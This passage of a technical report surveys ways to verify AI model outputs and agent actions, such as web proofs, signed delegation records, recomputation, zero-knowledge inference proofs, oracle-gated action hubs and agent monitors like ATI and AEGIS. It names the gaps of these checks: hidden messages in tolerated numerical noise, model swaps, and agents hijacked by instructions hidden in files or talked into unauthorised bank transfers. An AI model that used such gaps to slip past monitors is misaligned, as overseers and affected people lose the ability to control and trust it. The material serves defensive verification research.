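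The VET paper acknowledges that the host can still choose which outputs to reveal, delay a decision or replay an old one. It suggests using timestamps or public random values to guard against replay, but neither would reveal outputs the host discarded. The market data could also be wrong at its source. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, notes that if a server sends false data, the notarised transcript is still valid.

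### What the proofs cost

VET's developers timed five hosted models with a 500-byte request and a reply of about one kilobyte. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
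| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The TEE proxy added at most 18% to the time of a direct call. A web proof added 16% to 77% for the first message, and the overhead grew with the conversation because the agent sends the whole history with each request and the notary has to process all of it. The developers say the slowdown is typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message it was more than threefold for four of the five models, and the smallest model took nearly eight times as long as a direct call. These multiples are relative to the direct time for a single message, so they somewhat overstate the effect if a model itself slows down in long conversations.

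These figures also depend on VET opening the next notarised connection while the model is still answering the current message, which hides part of the set-up time. Running the notary inside an enclave increased the total for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12%. For a VeriTrade decision, the developers measured 5.8 seconds with a web proof for the model call and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy, a difference that hardly matters to an agent that trades occasionally.

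The tests ran in data centres with very fast connections. On slower networks, web proofs take much longer because the two parties exchange about 30 megabytes before the handshake begins. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives 14.5 seconds on a simulated cable connection and 3.6 on fibre, compared with 1.6 and 1.0 in proxy mode. VET's notaries also limited each session to 64 kilobytes in each direction, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text. A lender's agent that sent long financial documents to its model would exceed this limit.

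### Which model was behind the server?

A web proof shows that the provider's server sent a reply, but not which weights produced it. The request may name version 4 and the reply may repeat the name, but the name is only text and doesn't prove that version 4 ran. The lawyer can conclude that the lender asked for version 4 and that the provider answered. If she trusts the provider, that largely settles her question about this reply. If the lender hosts version 4 behind its own API, she still has to take the lender's word that version 4 produced the reply.

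The proof is more useful against resellers, some of which offer access to well-known models through unofficial "shadow" APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited such services. Its test cases, modelled on patterns in the audit, included an endpoint that advertised GPT-5 but ran GLM-4-9B. Guan (2026) reports in *AEX* that the audit found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and that 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. A lender that used a shadow API couldn't produce a web proof from the official provider's server, but a web proof wouldn't reveal a substitution by the official provider itself.

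Guan proposes that providers sign their replies. The signature covers a hash of the request and a hash of the reply, so the lawyer could check it months later without a notary. If a reply arrives in pieces, a hash chain reveals whether any are missing or out of order. The client chooses which parts of the request the signature covers. The signature can also record that a field was absent, so that a service in between can't add it unnoticed. Guan tested a prototype locally, but providers would have to adopt the scheme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* raises the same objection to modifying TLS so that websites sign their data. Guan also states that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or that the provider added no hidden prompt.

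An auditor can use statistical tests to look for a model switch without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an API that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, which is hard to detect when the share is small. The auditor checks how likely the advertised model would be to write a given batch of replies. This requires a copy of the model's weights, which closed providers don't release. The result also applies to the whole batch, so it couldn't show which model declined application 118. Stronger evidence would have to cover the computation itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that do this for individual API replies.

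### Signed outputs and delegation between agents

An agent may also hand part of its work to an agent at another company. Suppose the lender's agent asks an outside firm's agent to check the applicant's income. If something goes wrong, the lawyer needs to know who released the result and whether the lender requested it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses separate evidence for each question.

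The company's software signs a record for the output containing its hash, an expiry time and a nonce. The agent never holds the signing key, so someone who manipulates the agent through a malicious document can't make it sign false records. But the software will still sign any harmful text the agent produces.

For the delegation, Liu and Yu compare three designs. In a linked list, the firm's record contains a hash of the lender's record, and only the firm signs it. The Merkle version replaces that hash with the root of a tree covering all earlier records, but again only the firm signs. The third design is a directed acyclic graph, a network of records without loops, in which both companies sign each handover:

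```
handover  = label || H(lender's record) || firm's record
signed by   the lender's key and the firm's key
```

A thief who steals the firm's key could try to make it look as if the lender requested the applicant's medical records. In the first two designs, he can hash any lender record he has seen and sign a new record that points to it. The checker accepts the new record because these designs don't require the lender to agree to it. In the third design, he also needs the lender's signature, and Liu and Yu prove that he can't produce one without breaking the signature scheme or the hash function.

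| Stolen key | Forgery | Linked list or Merkle version | Both companies sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | A request the lender never made | Accepted | Rejected |
| The firm's | New versions of the firm's own later records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both | An invented handover | Accepted | Accepted |

Each record also contains its signed position in the path, so a checker can detect when part of the path is missing. The checker accepted none of 27,000 altered paths. Liu and Yu treat this as a test of their software, not a measure of security, because a correct checker should reject all of these paths by design.

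In a test with a real language model and three services on one laptop, all 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification. They took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without evidence. The linked list took 826 milliseconds although it requires less work, so much of the difference between these times is ordinary variation. Creating and checking the double-signed evidence took about 28 milliseconds. On three Amazon servers, all 1,000 valid paths passed. Creating the evidence took about 4 milliseconds there, and checking it took about 5. Those times exclude the model, encrypted connections and a separate service for storing keys.

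Double signing requires the lender's signing service to be online for every handover, and the handover fails if the service rejects the request or doesn't respond. Liu and Yu therefore recommend using the linked list within a company and double signatures between companies.

Their design also assumes that each company's software signs what it actually released, whereas VET assumes the host may be dishonest. The lawyer would still need a proof of the model call to show that a model wrote the refusal.

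## Checking committed evidence by recomputation

A web proof shows what a model provider's server sent, but not which weights produced it. An expert could settle this by running version 4 on application 118 and checking whether it produces the same refusal. Unlike hardware attestation, this doesn't require the applicant's lawyer to trust the lender's chips. The expert would need a record of the input and output that the lender can no longer change, access to the weights, and a calculation that gives the same result when repeated, which is hard to achieve with language models.

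In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes an inspection system based on recomputation. He wrote this 2026 working draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The system is meant for rival states that have agreed to limit AI, for example by using only approved models. These states don't trust each other's chips, and Cankaya doubts they would trust a commercial enclave, because its manufacturer may be unable to resist a government. He published the draft partly so that experts could correct it, and nobody has built the full system.

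### Capture now, evaluate later

One state owns the data centre, and the other is the verifier. The procedure has seven steps:

1. A network tap copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers. The tap can't be reprogrammed and doesn't know whether it is copying a prompt, a reply or a file.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends out only signed hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner and the verifier the same signal.
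3. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which request.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching traffic, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, to an isolated facility inside its own data centre.
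6. The owner, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers in this facility. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model and tests whether the use was allowed.
7. If the three results agree, a short verdict leaves the facility.

Cankaya separates capture from evaluation because they have conflicting requirements. Capture runs all the time, at full network speed and next to the owner's secrets, so the tap has to be simple enough for both states to inspect. Evaluation needs large programs, which give an attacker more flaws to exploit, but it handles only a small sample and can run slowly behind strict controls. The separation also means the owner commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. The verifier can examine old records with new software, so a cheat would have to withstand tests developed later.

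The verifier may not trust the fast AI chips that rerun the model. Cankaya therefore has a small, trusted device give the chips the inputs but withhold the output that the owner claimed, so that a compromised chip can't copy it.

A tap gives better evidence of completeness than a log written by the lender's software, because the software doesn't control what the tap records. This holds only if all traffic passes through a tap, and a secret data centre would have none. Cankaya relies on guards and inspections to prevent extra cables, and on filters and jamming to limit hidden signals over radio or power lines. He aims to keep such channels below kilobits per second rather than eliminate them.

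If the owner can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A recomputed reply that differs from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the owner may have used a different model, logged a wrong setting or had a hardware fault. If the three sets of computers produce different results, no verdict leaves the facility and the two states investigate. A malicious device could leak one bit by deliberately causing a mismatch, so the states would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

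### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of picking an honest record, so:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that every check picks an honest record is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The verifier therefore catches the cheating 63.4% of the time.

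| Records checked | 1% of records are false | 0.1% of records are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. Cankaya considers this enough to deter a state that would cheat only if it expected to go undetected.

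The formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check worked only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching an owner who falsified 1% of records, instead of 95%. The formula also assumes that the verifier picks each record independently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a verifier who checks 50 batches, each containing 64 requests that a chip processes together. It counts these as 3,200 samples and calculates a 96% chance of detecting an owner who misreports 0.1% of requests. But if the owner confined its cheating to whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 independent samples and a 4.9% chance of detection.

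The applicant's lawyer knows which record she wants, so she can ask for application 118 directly. Random checks are of little use to her. If the lender had falsified one record out of a million, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Random checks suit a regulator who wants to know whether the lender regularly falsifies records.

If 1% of honest records failed recomputation, 300 checks of an honest owner's records would have a 95.1% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With false alarms this common, a dishonest owner could dismiss a real mismatch as one of them.

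### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software then usually picks a token partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. The lender shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until version 4 declined the application, then record only that run, which would still pass recomputation.

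Rounding is harder to reproduce. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. With only three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

A graphics chip splits long sums into parts and adds the parts together. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, and therefore on how many other customers are using the server. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), changing the batch size altered a text model's numerical outputs by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision.

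Such differences rarely matter, but they can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, and all the text after that token may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

### Repeating the calculation exactly

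Cankaya's experiments show that most of this variation isn't random. Using unmodified software, he got results that were identical to the last bit whenever five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the server used
- the way the server split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a server is running, so Cankaya argues that the owner needs to log little more than one extra number per step. Servers that read new prompts and continue older replies in the same step must also log the length of each text. He found one real source of randomness. Some programs for models with integer-compressed weights add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the owner would have to avoid those programs.

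Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need the same chip that ran the model. For one part of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared. He hasn't extended it to other manufacturers' chips or to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. He estimates that tens to hundreds of server processors could check enough samples for strong assurance, but he hasn't optimised the emulator for speed.

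Exact replay can also expose hidden work, because a request the owner secretly added to a batch might change the rounding in the other replies. This check isn't reliable, since some batch sizes gave identical results, and for prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

An owner can instead use programs whose results don't depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had got 80 different replies in a test on the large Qwen model. When it repeated the test with such programs in September 2025, all 1,000 replies were identical. Estimates of the slowdown differ. Cankaya puts it at about 20% of throughput, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for the baseline version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one request in a batch needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use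 the slower programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a negligible slowdown in generating text with programs DeepSeek wrote itself.

A server's "deterministic" setting may not be enough to prevent mismatches, though. *Vosti* (2026) tested such modes in two widely used systems, vLLM and SGLang, while also varying how the server divided long prompts and reused earlier work, and both systems still produced mismatches. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch so that the server can keep most of its faster programs.

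Recomputation can also check how a model was trained. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record each training step in a signed hash chain, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. Their system then replays randomly chosen steps. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer. However, their fast version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't forge its behaviour.

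### Tests that tolerate numerical noise

If the lender and the expert use different chips, she can allow for small differences. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test for this called Token-DiFR. The expert gives the model the prompt and the recorded reply together, which is faster than writing the reply again. At each position, she adds the random numbers from the shared seed to the model's scores and finds the token she would have picked:

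gap = score of her token − score of the recorded token

If she picks the same token, the gap is zero. This happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Suppose her token scores 9.42 and the recorded one 9.41. The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

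Karvonen and colleagues used the test to distinguish a normal model from one compressed to 4 bits per weight. With 300 tokens, it achieved an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. If the lender had compressed version 4 to save money, a one-page refusal might therefore be enough to reveal the compression. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8-bit precision.

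The test was weakest when the honest runs came from several types of chip, because it then had to tolerate more noise. On one mixture-of-experts model, the standard version couldn't reliably detect an increase in the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1. When the hardware and software matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Logging the type of chip therefore helps even when nobody attempts an exact match.

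Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their tests at a false-positive rate of 1%. A regulator who applied that threshold to 10,000 honest records would flag about 100 of them, and would need a second, stricter test before accusing anyone. Cankaya warns that any tolerated noise leaves room for hidden messages in a model's output. Statistical tests can limit how much information those messages carry, but can't reduce it to zero.

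A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares fingerprints of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it doesn't check how the software chose the tokens, so the lender could write the refusal by hand, run version 4 over the text and submit a valid fingerprint.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

In all these checks, equipment outside the lender's control needs the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this. The lender publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and later proves a statement of this form:

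reply = F(committed weights, prompt, seed)

F is the model's calculation, written as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. The proof lets the lawyer check that all the equations hold, with a negligible chance of error, without seeing the weights. She then compares the commitment with the one the audit firm approved. The proof doesn't show that the application data was accurate or that the lender sent only this reply.

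Cankaya treats these proofs as his second choice until they take less computation. An early system for language models, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 47.8 seconds, excluding one-off set-up, for a 7-billion-parameter model over the same number of tokens, which was 249 times as long as running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, so timings from different tests aren't directly comparable.

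Newer systems handle larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one such system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Tokens in the example | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 803 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |
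| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached a 70-billion-parameter model, in a single run, by proving only a sample of the model's layers.

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. The proof isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

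FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when somebody has cut a reply short. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point where the reply stops. It takes the seed from a number that the client supplies, so the lender couldn't keep trying seeds until the model declined.

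These systems prove a whole-number version of the model, not the version with rounded arithmetic that servers normally run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two Qwen3 models lost less, at most 1.7 points on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. A lender that wanted to prove its decisions would have to run the whole-number version for its customers, because Sable couldn't prove a refusal that the ordinary model wrote in January.

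Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. In his draft, Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, with 100 set aside to produce proofs at zkLLM's speed. They would complete about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. This assumes that the proofs cover the same calculation that the servers ran, which isn't true of today's servers. Proving the original rounding step by step is still an open problem.

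*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an alternative that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals only a small part of them. Checking that part takes about 12 milliseconds.

### Signed readings of internal activations

Some developers want to sign measurements of a model's internal state as well as its replies. The plan for *geometry-of-trust*, an open-source prototype, describes a program that reads a model's activations and produces a score for a concept such as honesty. The score comes from a probe, a simple formula fitted to labelled examples:

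reading = wᵀ Φ h + b,  where Φ = Uᵀ U

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are learned from the examples. The matrix *U* turns activations into token scores, so Φ gives more weight to activations that affect the model's output. The program signs the reading together with hashes of the model and the input.

The plan describes three levels of checking. A checker can verify the signature, inspect the confidence values in the record, or extract the activations again and confirm that the readings match bit for bit. The confidence values add little for now because the prototype doesn't calibrate them against real outcomes.

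The last check is the strongest, but it is harder than the plan implies. The plan lists what must stay the same, including the weights, the precision and the input, and treats any remaining difference between honest runs as a bug. The list leaves out the type of chip, the software versions and the batch size, all of which changed the results in Cankaya's experiments. The prototype's reproducibility test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it reads the same saved activations twice.

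Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reading measures honesty. If the honest examples used to fit the probe were mostly polite and the dishonest ones mostly rude, the probe might measure politeness, and everyone who repeated the calculation would get the same misleading number. The plan excludes interpretation from its scope and describes a probe without independently chosen examples as "sophisticated self-certification". To support the label, a tester would need new examples, such as polite lies and rude truths, and the readings would have to track honesty rather than politeness.

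## Oracles whose verdict decides whether an agent may act

All the evidence about application 118 reaches the lawyer after the lender has turned it down. The lender can still reopen that decision, but some actions, such as giving a patient a drug, can't be undone. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, therefore puts verification before the action, an idea he borrows from the rules for doctors. A doctor prescribing a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different authority, but nobody supervises her reasoning.

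### The hub and the fact oracles

In this design, the agent can plan freely but can't carry out certain high-risk actions itself. To get one done, it goes through four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A program called the hub returns a random intent identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts the source of each piece of evidence. Each source checks one condition and signs its answer.
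3. The agent takes the signed answers to the hub, which checks them and applies a fixed policy. The hub refuses unless the policy permits the action.
4. If the policy permits it, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

Salfeld-Nebgen calls the sources oracles, as blockchain developers do, because they supply facts about the world. But the hub does the verifying, so it acts as the oracle in an evidence chain. A clearer name for the sources is "fact oracles".

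In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, the answer about drug interactions looks roughly like this:

```
source_id    drug_interaction_oracle
intent_id    int-9d2e
expires_at   12:05
payload      drug_interaction_cleared: true
             is_controlled_substance: true
signature    over all of the above
```

The signature covers the intent identifier, so the agent can't reuse this clearance for another prescription, which would have a different identifier. It also covers the expiry time, so the agent can't use the clearance after it expires. The agent carries the answers but doesn't have the keys to forge or change them.

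The payload in the sample doesn't include the patient or the drug, so unless the fact oracle gets those details from the hub, the agent could ask about the wrong patient under the right identifier. Salfeld-Nebgen also doesn't say that the hub cancels an identifier after use, and without that rule the agent could submit the same answers twice before they expire.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies rules that would close both gaps. The decision must cover the complete, final action, including, for example, the amount and recipient of a payment, and each permission works only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded.

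### A dosage calculation, check by check

Some conditions require a calculation. Salfeld-Nebgen mentions dosage as an example but doesn't work through it. Suppose the agent wants to prescribe a controlled painkiller at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the patient weighs 70 kilograms. The agent runs a dosage program that experts have audited and whose hash the hub has on file. It then gives the hub the result, 7 milligrams, with either an enclave's attestation or a zero-knowledge proof that this program produced it. The hub ignores any dose that comes without such proof.

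The agent submits everything at 12:06, a minute after the interaction clearance expired. It gets a new clearance and tries again at 12:08.

| What the hub checks | At 12:06 | At 12:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Does each signature match the key on file for that source? | Yes | Yes |
| Does each answer contain int-9d2e? | Yes | Yes |
| Is every answer still current? | No, so the hub refuses | Yes |
| Is every required answer there? | Not reached | Yes |
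| Did the registered program calculate the dose? | Not reached | Yes |
| Does the policy permit the prescription? | Not reached | Yes |

For the last check, the hub combines the verified facts and applies a policy such as this one, which adds a dose limit to Salfeld-Nebgen's:

```
permit if  drug_interaction_cleared
      and  the licence is valid and covers this class of drug
      and  age >= 18
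      and  dose <= 20 mg
      and  for a transfer patient: release_medical_records was executed
```

Salfeld-Nebgen requires the proof of the calculation to match the registered program but doesn't mention the program's input. An agent could run the right program on an invented patient weight and get a valid proof of the wrong dose. The proof should therefore also cover the input, so that the hub can compare the input with the weight that the patient records system signed.

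### Receipts as preconditions

The last line of the policy concerns patients from another hospital. Before the agent can prescribe for them, the hub must have approved and completed the release of their medical records. The agent proves this with a receipt that the hub signed when it completed the release. An organisation can use such receipts to make a long series of actions depend on one another without changing the agent.

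The hub has to check the type of each receipt. In *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a design for financial agents, a receipt for progress can't be used in place of one that authorises execution. The prototype doesn't stop an agent from reusing a receipt. Preventing this would require a list of used receipts.

A lost receipt is harder to handle. If the connection fails just after the hub sends a prescription to the pharmacy, the agent doesn't know whether the order went through. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) requires the agent to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the original request. If the agent assumed failure and sent a new request, the patient might get the drug twice.

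A receipt's independence also depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) distinguishes receipts signed on the operator's side from those signed by the service that received the request. If the first hospital runs the hub, the hub's receipt shows that the hospital's own software reported the release. A receipt from the second hospital would be better evidence that the records arrived, though it wouldn't show that they were complete.

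### A valid signature on a false fact

Suppose a nurse weighs the patient at 154 pounds and types 154 into a field meant for kilograms. The records system signs the number, and the dosage program correctly calculates 15.4 milligrams from it. Every check in the table succeeds, so the hub approves more than double the intended dose. This mistake is realistic. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* describes the same danger in a hospital where staff think in pounds but calculate doses in kilograms.

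Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub verifies who signed a fact but not whether the fact is true. A stricter policy would catch some errors. For example, a limit of 15 milligrams would have stopped this prescription, but it would also stop the correct dose for someone who really weighs 154 kilograms.

A fact can also stop being true before the hub acts on it, for example if a regulator revokes the doctor's licence at 12:07. The expiry time limits this risk but doesn't remove it. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a similar design for agents that manage computer systems, checks the live state of the system again immediately before the action. The paper lists signed false evidence from an authorised source as a remaining risk.

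### More oracles, liability and appeal

The fact oracles in Salfeld-Nebgen's design each attest to a different fact, so none of them checks another. If three oracles each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about 3% of the time. If all three reported the same fact instead, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

The errors often aren't independent, because all three oracles may read the weight from the same hospital record. Even if one of them weighs the patient again and reports 70, a majority vote will choose 154. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) makes this point about price data, where an outlier may be correct and an average wrong. It also describes an early blockchain system whose anonymous reporters could collude or all be the same person. Somebody therefore has to judge whether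 the oracles are independent, and *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) warns that this judge can become a new central authority.

Liability gives fact oracles a reason to be careful. A signature makes it hard for a source to deny what it asserted, and some blockchain systems require oracles to put down a deposit, which they lose if they report falsely. A deposit can deter lying if it is larger than the profit from a lie, but it won't prevent mistakes, such as a nurse using the wrong unit. Reputation works in a similar way. Caldarelli gives the example of a diploma signed by MIT. The signature doesn't prove that the student passed, but readers believe the diploma because MIT is unlikely to issue a fake one.

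An appeal can correct a decision if there is still time. The log contains the signed facts and the policy, so a review panel can repeat the hub's decision and see which fact determined it. The same facts will produce the same decision, so the panel also needs new evidence, such as a second weighing, to change it. An appeal could help a loan applicant or a patient whose prescription the hub refused. It would be too late for a patient who has already taken an overdose, although the log would help establish who was responsible.

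### The cost of refusing

The hub refuses whenever evidence is missing, and similar systems do the same. *Bounded Agents* (2026) blocks an action if the system can't reach its evidence store. Wu and colleagues distinguish between missing, expired, unknown and contradictory evidence, but none of these is enough for approval. The distinction helps whoever has to resolve the refusal, since expired evidence only needs renewing while contradictory evidence needs investigating.

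Under such rules, a server failure has the same effect as a failed check. Experience with prescribing software shows that blocking an action can harm people. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. In one, however, an alert that came close to blocking a risky drug combination delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

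A test that counts only blocked attacks won't show whether a policy also blocks legitimate actions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, all 879 attempts failed. But Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as giving the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked legitimate transfers too. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system and the contest.

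The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding the network trip. Uchibeke's specification also lets the system pass a request to a human instead of refusing it, but the reference software doesn't implement this yet.

He and Yu reduce the amount of checking by matching it to the possible harm. Restarting a simple service needs only an automatic policy check, while changing a firewall needs several automated reviewers and human approval. If the system can't find out whether a permission is still valid, it refuses only the more consequential actions. In 2,500 trial requests on one workstation, this approach required 68.2% fewer human approvals than sending every request to a person, and the rate of unsafe approvals was 0.4%. For emergencies, they recommend narrow, short-lived permissions and a mandatory review afterwards, rather than a way to bypass the system. A hospital could similarly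 let a doctor prescribe when the hub has no answer, provided that she, not the agent, takes responsibility.

### Checking the agent before it runs or while it works

Two other systems check the agent itself rather than facts about a patient. Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the agent's set-up with an approved one before its model runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which compares the agent's actions with the job it was authorised to do while it works.

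| | ATI | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Agents that work across organisations | Agents on shared supercomputers |
| What it compares | The model, tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values | Files opened, network connections, programs run and data volumes with the job's limits |
| When | Before the model runs | Every second by default |
| After a mismatch | Refuses the request | Slows the agent, removes its file access, suspends the job or ends it |

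ATI also checks the agent's identity and certificate and applies rules to each tool call. Nguyen and Husain tested it in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models. With all these checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Those totals include some values that they inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks they tested throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with ATI and 91% without it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

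The comparison with approved values made the clearest difference when somebody had replaced the model. It stopped all of these attacks, which had all succeeded without it because the substitute did the job and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The lawyer in the loan case suspects this kind of swap.

The measurements in the simulation are unsigned. Nguyen and Husain write that "a signature would add nothing here", because the agent and the checker run in the same process and no separate, untrusted party supplies the measurement. This is correct for the simulation, but between two companies the measurement comes from the other company. Their released software therefore requires the calling agent to send a signed report of its current model, tools and prompt. The caller's own computer produces that report and, if compromised, could sign a false one. The caller's organisation also chooses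 the approved values, so a match is weak evidence if that organisation is the suspect. The published results come from the simulation, where ATI checked the agent that received the request, so they don't measure how well one company can check another's agent.

An approved agent can still do something it shouldn't, for example by following instructions hidden in a file. ATI's checks stopped 52% of such attacks, but 51% failed even with no defence. AEGIS addresses this problem by comparing an agent's actions with a signed profile of what its job needs. A person can write the profile, or a language model can draft it from the job description. A collector in the operating system records the agent's actions and signs a report every second, and a central verifier checks the report against the profile. The verifier also compares agents with each other, because two agents can pass data between them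 in a way that looks harmless in each one's record.

On a real server, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds, half the reporting interval, because Li and colleagues started each attack midway through an interval. By the time of detection, the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. In a separate test with six ordinary workflows and 42 actions, AEGIS raised no false alarms. The samples are small and don't show how often a busy computing centre would see a false alarm.

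AEGIS detects the first forbidden step after it has happened, so it is better suited to actions whose damage grows over time than to a single irreversible action, such as issuing a prescription. Its verdict depends on the profile. If the lender's profile allowed the agent to open medical records, AEGIS would report that the agent had complied. Li and colleagues assume that the operating system and the collector are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a computing centre that wants to protect itself from hijacked agents. The lender would control both, so the applicant's lawyer would need a hardware attestation of the collector before relying on its reports.
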